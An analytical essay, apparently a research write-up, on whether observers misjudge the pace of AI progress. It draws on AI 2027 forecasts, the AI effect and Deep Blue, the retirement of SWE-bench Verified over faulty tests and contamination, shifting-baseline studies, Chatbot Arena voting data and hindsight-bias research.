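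The figure depends on how they combine the predictions. Weighting all 15 equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven concern computing power, so they averaged within categories first. The results also varied widely between measures. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the rate in a central version of the authors' 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the rate on the graph they had published, which contained an error.

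The scenario also overestimated how much AI would speed up AI research, because it started from too high a baseline. AI Futures Project explains that it estimated the speedup for early 2025 before METR had published its first trial. It has since lowered that estimate so much that its figure for late 2025 is about what it had originally assumed for the start of the year.

AI 2027 was an unusually fast scenario, so its misses are weak evidence of what most informed people expected. A survey in which several hundred people made forecasts for 2025 is a better guide. Eli Lifland, who ran the survey, reports in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (2026) that the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public attention to AI. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. This is some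 of the best evidence that informed observers judge the pace fairly, though it covers only one year.

Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, moved their expected dates later during 2025 and then earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They cited METR's revised time horizons and results from new models. Kokotajlo now thought that horizons were doubling every four months, rather than the five and a half he had assumed, and he was impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. Both wrote that AI programming had improved faster than they expected over the previous few months.

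In August 2026 AI Futures Project reported that its forecast dates had moved slightly earlier again, and it raised its estimate of the pace to 70–90% of the scenario's. But it had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions from the calculation, including the SWE-bench prediction, which had been far off, so some of the increase may come from that change.

### Overrating impact while underrating capability

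Much of the evidence that people overrate AI concerns its impact. METR's trials measured how long developers took to complete tasks, and Demirer and colleagues measured what developers released. Driverless cars involve both capability and impact, because Tesla needed cars that could drive themselves safely before it could run a large service.

The evidence that people overrate capability is more mixed. Simon's prediction and the failed SWE-bench forecast both overestimated it, but Ajeya Cotra's forecast of time horizons for 2026 was too low, and the people surveyed about 2025 were about right on benchmarks. People don't always overrate impact either, at least if revenue is a sign of it, since the same respondents underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow.

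People can overrate AI's impact while underrating its capability. A developer might believe both that AI has doubled her output, when AI has raised it by a fifth, and that the best models can manage only half-hour jobs, when they can manage jobs of several hours. One mistake can lead to the other. If she assumes that a more capable AI must quickly raise everyone's output, and then learns that output has hardly risen, she may decide that AI has not improved much. METR worried that readers would draw this kind of conclusion from its first trial, despite its time-horizon results.

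The two views do conflict over what AI can do dependably. If only the best demonstrations had improved, unimpressed observers would be right about the systems people use. Time horizons at an 80% success rate have grown, which counts against this, because a model cannot reach that rate through occasional luck. But METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, so people who judge by such scores may still expect too much of AI at work.

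## The case that changing standards for AI is mostly learning

Around 1970 the computer scientist Larry Tesler remarked that "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". He was describing what people now call the AI effect, in which observers stop treating a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. On the third view, observers who raise their standards in this way usually have a good reason. They have seen a machine pass a test without having the wider ability that the test was supposed to indicate, so they have learned that the test was a bad one.

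### The AI effect

Tesler's remark is usually quoted as "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet", but he corrects this version in *CV*, a page on his website. The usual version is about a label, and it holds if people merely stop calling things "AI" once they work. Tesler was talking about intelligence itself. He thought many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so to them whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something other than intelligence. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter included the remark, which came to be known as Tesler's theorem, in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), his popular book about minds and machines.

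The historian Pamela McCorduck saw the same reaction to early programs that played checkers or solved simple problems. François Chollet quotes her description of "a chorus of critics to say, 'that's not thinking'" in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). She later wrote that the dispute was about a social definition of thinking, not a scientific one, and that it mattered most to intellectuals whose identity rested on their intelligence.

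Hawley (2019), in *Challenges for an Ontology of Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that many people stopped thinking of speech recognition as AI once phones and smart speakers did it well. He points out that someone who says "That's not really AI, that's just..." may be reserving the term for machines with human-like general ability, or may have come to think less of the technology. The change of label alone is therefore weak evidence that people underestimate progress. Someone who calls dictation "just a feature" may know how much it has improved.

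### What chess was supposed to show

In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon proposed chess as a challenge for AI because people generally thought playing it well required thinking. According to *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025), he expected brute-force calculation to produce a weak player at best. Hofstadter went further in 1979, predicting that no program would beat everyone at chess unless it was generally intelligent, in which case it might turn down a game because it was bored and wanted to talk about poetry.

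IBM's Deep Blue proved him wrong. It took the opening game of a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in February 1996, and won a rematch in May 1997, by examining about 200 million positions a second. Between the two matches, the computer scientist Ernest Davis pointed out in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that Deep Blue could not answer the question "What is checkmate?" or work out whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one.

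After Deep Blue's first match, Hofstadter said, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." The Spokesman-Review ran the New York Times report that quoted him under the title *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*.

A rough calculation shows why this was reasonable. Suppose someone in 1979 gave a future chess machine a 10% chance of being generally intelligent. They thought a generally intelligent machine would have a 90% chance of beating the world champion, and any other machine a 1% chance. If the machine won, they should have become 91% confident that it was generally intelligent. Deep Blue showed that the 1% was much too low. If the right figure is 50%, a win should raise their confidence only from 10% to 17%. They have changed their mind about what winning at chess shows, while their idea of intelligence and their opinion of how well the machine plays have stayed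 the same.

Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, explains why people had misjudged chess as a test of intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it with a general ability that could also have helped them learn many other things. A machine can instead get its skill from its programmers or from huge amounts of training data. In Deep Blue's case, Chollet would credit the intelligence to the researchers. He concludes that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task itself tests how well a system learns new skills across a broad range of tasks.

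Herbert Simon, who had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be chess champion within a decade, said that Deep Blue did think, because it discarded useless moves without following them up, much as people do. Whether dropping chess as a standard was learning therefore depends on whether intelligence means breadth. Hofstadter had already assumed that meaning in 1979, so nobody invented it to exclude Deep Blue.

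### Reasons that would exclude any machine

After Deep Blue's first match, Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, told his students that computers were many years from challenging the best players. McDermott (1997) admitted his mistake in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, written after the second match, and agreed that Deep Blue was too narrow to be intelligent. It could not pick up a chess piece or discuss the game it had just won.

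However, he dismissed commentators who called it unintelligent because it searched "blindly". He argued that any real explanation of intelligence has to end in small steps that are not themselves intelligent, whether in neurons or in computer code. Grandmasters may recognise good moves by unconsciously comparing a position with thousands they have studied. If so, a computer that did the same would look just as blind, because we could see it checking the positions one by one.

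Time's *How Hard Is Chess* comes closest to simply abandoning an earlier standard. The essay grants that no human could beat the world champion without significant intelligence, and that people used to think only minds could do such things. It concludes that Deep Blue has no more of a mind than a flowerpot and that its victory shows how good humans are at building machines, though one could say that of anything a machine did.

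There is some experimental evidence for the motive Tesler suspected. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Santoro and Monin had about 800 people read an article on either the AI revolution or trees, then rate how essential 20 attributes are to being human. Those who read about AI gave higher ratings to attributes that people think machines lack, such as personality and morality. They had not learned that any test was a bad measure, so the third view cannot explain the difference. But the researchers asked what makes people human, not whether machines are intelligent, and someone could change their answer to the first question but not the second.

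### From the Turing test to general intelligence

Researchers had lost interest in the Turing test well before GPT-4.5 succeeded at it in 2025, so the muted reaction is a less clear case of retreat than it first seems. In the experiment, which Pothos and Widdows describe, judges who had to pick out the human in a text conversation chose OpenAI's model in 73% of cases. Scientific American remarks that this barely made the news, though the test had been the main benchmark of machine intelligence since 1950. But Chollet had already called the test a red herring in 2019 because it relies on unreliable human judges, and argued that Turing had meant it mainly as a device in a philosophical argument.

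Researchers had meanwhile devised other tests from tasks that people found easy and machines could not do. The Winograd schema challenge, proposed in 2012, consists of questions such as what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big". Several systems could handle it by 2020. In Chollet's own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), the solver works out a rule from a few patterns on a grid and applies it to a new one. OpenAI's o3 did very well on ARC in late 2024 but exceeded the official limits on energy use.

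These are sensible ways to find out what AI still lacks. They also mean that the newest test will always show AI failing, because its designers chose questions that AI gets wrong. Someone who hears only about the latest test could follow AI for ten years and think it had always been bad at the things that matter. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls for tests that do not saturate at human level, which would at least let a series run longer before it had to be replaced.

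The term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) dates from 1997, the year Deep Blue beat Kasparov, and caught on in the 2000s as a name for a machine with the breadth that Deep Blue lacked. Its definition now matters commercially as well as philosophically. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depend on whether OpenAI has reached it. Under an October 2025 agreement, an expert panel must verify any announcement by OpenAI that it has done so.

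Even a written definition leaves the panel room to change its standard. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no clear reference point because people differ so much in education, culture and the tools they use. The charter has the same problem because it does not specify whether AI has to outperform an average worker or the best specialist. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) adds that benchmarks mostly reward well-specified tasks, while human intelligence often shows most clearly when goals conflict and information is missing. If the panel gave more weight to performance in those situations, it would raise its standard without changing the definition.

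According to the Scientific American article, a friend of the writer thinks most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike. They may well have, but people in 1995 also believed that a machine had to think to beat the world chess champion. Their reaction to it would be better evidence of how far AI has come since then than of whether it is intelligent.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

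When a benchmark turns out to be bad, dropping it is justified but can still make past progress harder to see. SWE-bench Verified is a recent example. It has 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each one, a model reads the problem description and the existing code, then writes a change that has to pass tests the model cannot see. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench and removed those they thought unclear or unfair (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024).

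The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test explained the small gain. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Many of the hidden tests rejected correct solutions, including one that required a specific function name the problem description never mentioned.

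OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that models had seen some of the problems and solutions during training. Every model it tested, including ones from Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem's exact wording for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For one of them, it mentioned in its reasoning that a later version of the software had added a feature required by the hidden tests but not by the problem description.

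These faults affect scores in opposite directions. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the set. If a model can solve these only when it has seen the answers, a model that hasn't could score at most about 84%. Contamination raises scores, and 31 problems are worth 6.2 points. A gain of a few points near the top of the scale might therefore come from better programming or better recall, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. AI 2027 forecast a mid-2025 score slightly above the rough 84% ceiling, but the actual score was well below it.

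OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the test "Flawed". OpenAI recommends SWE-bench Pro instead. It calls that test "not perfect" but found it much less contaminated. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a survey that found widespread overlap between training data and popular benchmarks, so other tests are probably contaminated too.

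But the old test was one of the few that showed the large gain from GPT-4's generation to GPT-5's. Faulty problems cannot explain that gain, since they lower scores. Contamination may explain some of it, but OpenAI did not estimate how much.

SWE-bench Pro scores cannot simply continue this series. Unless researchers link the two tests, for example by running old models on the new one, people who start with SWE-bench Pro will have a 2026 baseline and will not see earlier progress. Keeping the old problems would not have been enough to prevent this. In February 2026, Epoch AI significantly upgraded the software that models use to attempt them, so even its own scores from before and after may not be comparable.

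*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) criticizes benchmarks more broadly, arguing that many of the best-known ones do not measure what they claim to and mislead the public into thinking that AI is becoming more human-like. If so, losing a benchmark matters less. But this argument is about how to interpret scores. SWE-bench Verified still shows that models can fix many more of the same 500 bugs than they used to, whether or not it measures human-like intelligence.

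### Telling learning from retreat

When someone raises a standard that a machine has just met, they may have learned something or may just not want to concede. Three questions help distinguish these cases. The first is whether they stated the new standard before the machine met the old one, since anyone who picks a standard afterwards can pick whatever the machine happens to lack. The second is whether the new standard predicts particular failures that the old one missed, as a better measure of wider ability should. The third is whether they would accept a machine that met the new standard as decisive, because otherwise they are not really proposing a test.

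The people who said that Deep Blue was too narrow to be intelligent do well on all of these. Hofstadter had described in print the wider ability that Deep Blue lacked 18 years before Kasparov lost the rematch. He had also described a machine that would count as intelligent, one that could beat anyone at chess and would sometimes rather talk about poetry. Their standard implied that Deep Blue would fail at things other than chess, and it could not even answer questions about chess.

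The Time essay does badly. It says people had thought that only minds could do such things, but it gave up that standard after a machine had met it. Its comparison of Deep Blue to a flowerpot gives no basis for predicting what Deep Blue cannot do. No later achievement would be decisive either, because one could always credit the builders.

The philosopher John Searle also dismissed Deep Blue, but he had not changed his standard. He had argued for years that machines could not think, and said that human intelligence requires consciousness. That standard is useless for judging the pace of AI, because a machine could improve enormously without coming any closer to meeting it.

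Hofstadter's next standard is harder to classify. His 1979 book treated chess as a creative pursuit comparable to music and literature. In 1996 he said progress in computer chess had persuaded him that music and literature were loftier, because they require a soul. He drew this distinction after computers had become strong at chess, and it did little to explain what chess programs lacked. But he also said he would find it terrible if a computer produced music or literature of artistic quality, so he apparently would not have dismissed the achievement.

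The questions can mislead if people apply them too strictly. Often nobody notices a flaw in a test until a machine exploits it, as happened with SWE-bench Verified, so a standard stated late may still be a better one. It is also reasonable not to treat a single test as decisive. Chollet warns that developers can "buy" skill at any fixed task with enough training data. He could still state in advance the limits on training and computing that a system must respect, as the official ARC rules did for energy.

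Even a good answer to all of them does not make the earlier progress any smaller. Someone who learned from Deep Blue that chess does not require general intelligence had no reason to think that computers had improved less at chess. They would underrate AI only if they stopped counting the improvement because it no longer seemed a sign of intelligence.

Today's chatbots can discuss both chess and poetry, so narrowness is no longer a good reason to dismiss them. Pothos and Widdows accept that chatbots have abilities beyond language, but think they still lack a body and, apparently, awareness. Researchers can test what an AI does with a body, and in 1997 McDermott had already mentioned picking up a chess piece. There is no agreed test for awareness, so anyone who makes it their standard will struggle to say what a machine would have to do to meet it.

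## Does the psychology of shifting baselines apply to AI?

In 1995 the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly argued that his colleagues underestimated how far fish stocks had fallen because each generation of scientists took the stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measured losses from there. The next generation started with fewer fish and took that smaller number as normal. Each scientist could correctly judge the decline during their own career while the profession lost track of the total. Pauly wanted his colleagues to make more use of anecdotes about past catches, which were sometimes the only evidence of earlier stocks.

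People who think that observers underrate AI are making a similar claim, but about something that is improving and observers who have lived through most of the change themselves. Researchers have studied moving baselines mainly with wildlife, weather and coloured dots, so their findings may not carry over to AI.

### Declining and recovering environments

Soga and Gaston reviewed 73 studies containing 77 measures of how people perceive environmental change. In 55 of the 64 measures that showed a clear trend in either direction (86%), older or more experienced people had higher baselines than younger ones, meaning they remembered a better environment or reported more decline. The pattern was strongest for the depletion of natural resources, mostly fish, where it appeared in 22 of 23 measures, compared with 24 of 31 for climate change.

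It is hard to judge the size of the effect from these counts, because they give each measure equal weight regardless of how many people took part or how much the age groups differed. In one Italian study, the youngest fishers named over 80% fewer depleted seabed species than the oldest, while some other studies found almost no difference between generations. Soga and Gaston also suspect that fisheries researchers who found no difference sometimes did not publish.

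As a technology improves, the baseline would shift upwards. Someone who first used a chatbot in 2025 starts from a higher baseline than someone who first used one in 2022, and so sees less of the improvement. Younger people had higher baselines in only nine of the 77 measures, and most of those differences were not statistically significant. But almost all the studies took place where the environment was getting worse, so upward shifts had little chance to appear. Soga and Gaston could not tell whether upward shifts are rare or researchers have seldom looked for them.

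The Chinese city of Harbin is a better test because its environment declined and then recovered. The number of fish species in its river fell from 79 in the 1970s to 34 in 2000, then rose to 64 by 2020. Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues asked 1,018 people how the area's green space, water quality and fish had changed, and compared their answers with official records (*Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery*, 2025). Most people were right about all three.

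However, people who had known the area before the recovery began tended to say that things had simply improved, leaving out the earlier decline. Gao and colleagues call this personal amnesia, in which people lose track of a state they experienced themselves. It is more relevant to AI than the change between generations that Pauly described, since most people who now judge AI were adults when ChatGPT came out. The Harbin results suggest that people notice improvement when it happens. They give less reason to think that people remember the starting point, which observers of AI need to know to judge how much it has improved.

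The number of correct answers depended on how long people had known the area, not on their age. If the same is true of AI, a 60-year-old who has used chatbots since 2022 should have a better sense of their progress than a 20-year-old who started last year.

### How quickly unusual weather becomes normal

Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, estimated how long people take to get used to unusual temperatures. They collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, and counted how many mentioned the weather in each county and week. They then related these counts to how far each county's temperatures over the previous 15 years had departed from its 1981–1990 averages.

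People posted more about the weather when a cold week was colder than the old average, but this effect wore off in places where temperatures had been 3°C below that average for more than five years in a row. They seemed to get used to unusually hot, humid weather even faster, though that estimate is less precise.

Moore and colleagues used the rate at which the effect faded to work out which past years people were using as their baseline. It was a weighted average of temperatures from two to eight years earlier, with the most weight on years two to four. They applied this moving baseline to 40 simulations of warming under high emissions. The United States warms a great deal this century relative to a fixed 1981–2010 baseline, but relative to the moving baseline, each year is on average only slightly warmer than normal, and 26% of years seem cooler than normal.

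In the same data, extreme temperatures also made people's posts that did not mention weather more negative, and this effect was still there after five to ten years. People still minded the weather after they had stopped remarking on it. Similarly, someone who no longer posts about new AI models may know exactly how much better they are than earlier ones. A fall in excited comment would be evidence of habituation, but it would not show that people had forgotten what earlier models were like.

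Moore and colleagues studied only average temperatures. They think that storms, floods and other acute events may be harder to get used to.

### Yes/no changes and broken records

How noticeable a gradual change is depends partly on how it is presented. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed participants either a graph of a town's winter temperatures or a record of whether the local lake had frozen each year. For a fictional town, they generated both sets of data with equally strong underlying trends.

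Across experiments with 799 people, Liu and colleagues found that those who saw yes/no data about a lake thought climate change had affected the town more than those who saw temperatures did. The difference was 0.40 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.26 to 0.54. At that size, a randomly chosen person from the yes/no group would give a higher rating than one from the temperature group about 61% of the time. *Informing the Boiling Frog* also reports that people who saw the lake data thought the temperature had changed more, although they had not seen any temperatures.

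A further experiment with about 400 people suggested a reason. People who saw the yes/no data were more likely to think there had been a sudden shift, and they agreed more about when it had happened, though the change was gradual. Yes/no data may therefore help people notice a trend but mislead them about its shape.

A day also either breaks a record or doesn't, and people cannot feel which. Hyde and Albarracín (2023), in *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions*, counted a record whenever a place was hotter than it had ever been on that date, so whether a hot day breaks a record depends partly on luck. Three days at 100°F in Philadelphia would break three records in the last week of July but none in the first week.

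Hyde and Albarracín compared weather records with a survey of 1,605 Americans in December 2022. Each record day in a person's county raised their rating of how much worse the heat had become nationally by 0.008 points on a five-point scale. The average person had experienced 7.2 record days, so records raised the average rating by only about 0.06 points. These estimates allow for how hot the year had been, and unusual heat had no clear effect on the ratings. Records did not significantly change whether people believed in climate change. Hyde and Albarracín think that records affected people through news and conversation, because forecasters typically compare today's weather with the historical data only when a record is broken.

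### When impressive results become common

In the blue-dot experiments described earlier, participants widened their idea of blue as the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%. Levari and colleagues could not prevent this by telling participants that blue dots would become rarer, asking them to be consistent, or offering $10 to each of the five most consistent people. A sudden fall in blue dots had the same effect as a gradual one. The researchers found similar changes when people judged whether faces were threatening and whether research proposals were unethical.

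The experiment most similar to the case of AI, in which blue dots became more common, involved only 22 Harvard students. The researchers tested the effects of warnings and payments only when blue dots became rarer.

Range-frequency theory is one explanation for these changes. As Albrecht and Spektor's *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* describes it, people judge an item partly by its position between the lowest and highest they have encountered, and partly by its rank among the others. Suppose the worst AI answer a user has seen deserves a score of 0, the best deserves 80, and an answer that deserves 60 beats 70% of the others. That answer is three-quarters of the way up the range, so if she gives both comparisons equal weight, she rates it 0.73 out of 1. Two years later, the best answers deserve 120, and the same answer is halfway up the range and beats only 30% of the others. Her rating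 falls to 0.40, both because the best answers have improved and because good answers have become more common.

Albrecht and Spektor doubt that this kind of concept change is universal. They cite body-size studies that found it in judgments of women but not of men, so researchers would need to test whether it also occurs in judgments of AI.

Feedback can reverse the tendency to widen a category as examples of it become rare. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) reported data from 51 people who judged 600 dots with feedback after each answer and another 600 without. In both sets, the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10% after the first 200. Without feedback, people became more likely to call a given shade blue once blue dots were rare, as in the original experiments. With feedback, they became less likely to. A second experiment,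 in which 48 people judged rounded and bumpy shapes, had similar results, except that people who did the feedback trials first did not widen the category in the later trials without feedback.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice that they are saying "blue" less often and think they have become too strict. People with feedback learn that more of their mistakes are now false alarms, so they become more cautious. The researchers did not test a category that becomes more common, or feedback that arrives late or only some of the time. Feedback also requires a correct answer, so a programmer can get feedback on whether an AI's code works but not on whether she should be impressed by it.

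### A toy model of a moving baseline

A simple model illustrates how a moving baseline would affect someone's sense of progress. Suppose AI capability doubles three times a year. This is faster than time horizons have doubled on average since 2019, but Kokotajlo assumed this rate in early 2026.

The observer starts with an accurate baseline, which then follows current capability with a lag of one year. The progress she feels is the gap *g* between current capability and her baseline, measured in doublings. AI improves by three doublings a year, while her baseline rises at a rate of *g* doublings a year as she gets used to it. After *t* years the gap is therefore 3 × (1 − e^−t), which levels off at 3.

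| Time since the start | Actual total change | Progress she feels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 doublings (8-fold) | 1.9 doublings (3.7-fold) |
| 2 years | 6 doublings (64-fold) | 2.6 doublings (6.0-fold) |
| 3 years | 9 doublings (512-fold) | 2.9 doublings (7.2-fold) |
| 4 years | 12 doublings (4,096-fold) | 2.9 doublings (7.7-fold) |
| 5 years, if the pace doubles after year 4 | 18 doublings (262,144-fold) | 4.9 doublings (29-fold) |

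After four years she thinks AI is about eight times as capable as when she started, but it is about 4,000 times as capable. The change she feels is close to the last year's progress, so if the pace doubles to six doublings a year, she feels nearly four times as much change within a year. An observer like this would badly misjudge how far AI has come but would be quite good at telling whether it is speeding up.

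She could still misjudge the pace in two ways. If she spreads the eightfold change she feels over the four years that have passed, she will conclude that AI doubles every 16 months instead of every four months. She could also mistake a change in her own lag for a change in AI's pace. If she starts trying every new model and gets used to each one in six months instead of a year, she will feel only 1.5 doublings of progress, and AI will seem to have slowed down when it has not. If AI's pace doubles as her lag halves, she will not notice the acceleration.

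The model is a version of adaptation-level theory, which the psychologist Harry Helson set out in 1964. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) explain in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* that, in this theory, people judge things against a reference that pools their past experiences, so the reference rises as their experiences improve. Brickman and Campbell later called the result a hedonic treadmill, because people's evaluations drift back to where they were.

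### How AI differs from fish and weather

In the toy model, the progress an observer feels settles at the pace of change multiplied by her lag. Warming is slow, so little of it is noticeable against the baseline that Moore and colleagues estimated. AI improves so quickly that even a one-year-old baseline leaves a large gap. AI progress also has no equivalent of a cool year, since *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that once AI has overtaken human experts on a test, it does not fall behind again. If people adjusted to AI with a four-year lag, closer to their lag for weather, the model's observer would feel 7.6 doublings after four years, and the figure would still be rising.

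Rapid progress therefore works against normalization if people adjust their baselines as time passes, but it may not if they adjust with each new system they try. New models have been taking the lead on Epoch's index about every seven weeks, and participants in the dot experiments adjusted within a single session.

Written records more clearly counteract normalization. Pauly's colleagues often had no measurements from before their time, whereas anyone can look up GPT-4's time horizon. But people have to consult the records and remember them. Soga and Gaston warn that informing people about past environments often has limited and short-lived effects. Second-hand accounts can also be wrong. In Harbin, people who got their environmental information from television knew less about the area's past than others did.

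People who use AI at work also get some feedback on how good it is, but that feedback is incomplete. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that workers typically learn whether an AI was right only when they follow its advice, so someone who ignores a good suggestion may never find out that it was good. AI also changes so fast that workers' beliefs may fall behind even if they keep revising them. This lag would make people underrate AI even if their baseline had not shifted, much as Lovely did in 2024.

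*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that each generation of AI that companies release without a catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter safety standards for the next. It does not measure this effect, and its claim is about how much risk people accept, not how fast they think AI is advancing. But the mechanism is similar, because in both cases people come to treat the latest state of affairs as normal.

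Famous milestones should make AI progress more noticeable, as broken heat records and data on whether lakes froze did for climate change. Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov was a yes/no event that people still remember. But heat records had only a very small effect, even though they are unusual enough to make the news. Records on AI benchmarks are routine, and even GPT-4.5's success at the Turing test got little attention. Yes/no events may also create an illusion of sudden change, so someone who remembers only Deep Blue and ChatGPT may think that AI stood still for 25 years and then leapt forward.

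It is hardest to say how much it matters that AI is improving. The environmental studies contain few upward shifts, perhaps because there were few improvements to study. People do have an easy check that Pauly's colleagues lacked, because they can rerun an old model if it is still available. Gostev did this with GPT-4, but most people have no reason to go back to a worse tool.

### A test on unchanged chatbots

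Chen and colleagues have come closest to measuring the effect directly in judgments of AI. They used Chatbot Arena, a public website where people ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models, and vote for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". Many of the models were fixed versions, so if people's verdicts on two of these models changed, the cause had to be the voters, their questions or the website.

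The researchers analysed 1.26 million votes on such pairs from May 2023 to August 2024. On average, voters rated both answers as bad in 17.1% of votes, and for any given pair this share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose for all fourteen pairs that had many votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Individual voters became harsher over time, so new users did not cause the whole rise. Among 24,508 voters followed for at least a month, the share rose by 1.90 points a month. Newcomers were also harsher from their first recorded vote, by 1.25 points for each month later they arrived. This resembles Pauly's account of fisheries scientists, except that the generations are months apart. It is unclear how quickly the standard moves, but it does not seem to jump after a single good answer, since people who had just seen a strong model were no harsher on the next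 pair.

Over the same period, the models on the site improved a lot. A typical model from August 2024 had an expected score of 78% against a typical one from May 2023, where 50% would mean no improvement. But the share of "both are bad" votes across the whole site hardly changed, going from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024. As in the toy model, people's satisfaction stayed about the same while the systems improved.

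Some of the rise may have other causes. The researchers identified voters by their internet addresses, so one apparent voter may sometimes be several people. They had no access to the questions themselves. The rise remained after they adjusted for language, topic and difficulty, but people may have started asking harder questions in ways these measures missed.

Chen and colleagues say that if voters did become harsher, they could have raised the quality they required or become better at spotting flaws, and the votes cannot show which. Someone who has learned to notice invented facts is right to reject an answer that she accepted a year earlier. Better detection of flaws would support the view that changing standards are mostly learning, while a rise in the required quality would be closer to concept change.

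The study also did not measure a shifted baseline in the sense of a wrong estimate of total progress. It had voters judge answers but did not ask them how good the models of 2023 had been or how much AI had improved since. Chen and colleagues say that nobody had previously examined whether the judges themselves change, so direct evidence on people's memories of earlier AI is even scarcer.

The votes suggest that people can still see progress after their standards rise. Throughout 2024, voters rejected both answers in more and more pairs, but when they did pick a winner from two answers shown side by side, they chose the stronger model as often as before.

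## Do people misremember what they expected of AI?

People who wrongly believe they saw each AI advance coming will think AI is moving at about the speed they predicted. Psychologists have studied this error, called hindsight bias, since the 1970s. Mathematics is the best place to look for it in judgments about AI, because in autumn 2026 AI solved famous problems that hundreds of people had made forecasts about a year earlier.

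### Experiments on remembered expectations

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, Fischhoff (1975) gave people short descriptions of unfamiliar events, each with four possible outcomes. One was an 1814 conflict between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told each of four groups that a different outcome had happened, and told a fifth group nothing about the outcome. People thought an outcome had been more likely if he had told them it happened, whether or not it really had. The outcome they were told also affected which details in the description they thought mattered.

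In two further experiments, Fischhoff asked people who knew the outcome to estimate how likely they would have thought it was if they hadn't known, and how likely it had seemed to others who didn't know. Both estimates were too high, and people were largely unaware that knowing the outcome had influenced them.

Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, tested how well people remembered their own forecasts. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, participants estimated the probability of various events, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao Zedong. After the visits, the researchers gave them an unannounced memory test, asking them to recall their estimates and say which events they believed had happened. According to the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, 84% of those tested after three to six months remembered giving higher probabilities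 than they had to events they thought had happened.

The average hindsight bias across later studies is modest. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) pooled 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and thinking it likely. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) pooled 95 and found a difference of 0.39 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.36 to 0.42). The two results are close, since a correlation of 0.17 equals about 0.35 standard deviations when the two groups are the same size. The effect is about as large as the one in the yes/no lake data on judgments of climate change.

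Guilbault and colleagues also found that the bias was smaller for real events than for almanac questions, such as how many keys a piano has, and smaller for good or bad outcomes than for neutral ones. AI news is about real events that people are rarely neutral about, so the bias may be weaker than average there.

Attempts to replicate Fischhoff's 1975 work have had mixed results. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in FORRT's database of replications, lists three. Chen et al. (2021) tested 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Pinto (2024) and Seda et al. (2025) failed to replicate the original result, and Seda's team concluded that the experiment replicates poorly. Hindsight bias is probably real, given the successful replication and the hundreds of older studies, but its size clearly depends on how researchers test for it.

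### What hindsight bias consists of, and what reduces it

*Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues, 2016) describes three components of hindsight bias: distorted memory ("I said it would happen"), a sense that the outcome was inevitable ("It had to happen"), and a sense that it was foreseeable ("I knew it would happen"). They need not occur together, as the experiment on older and younger adults showed.

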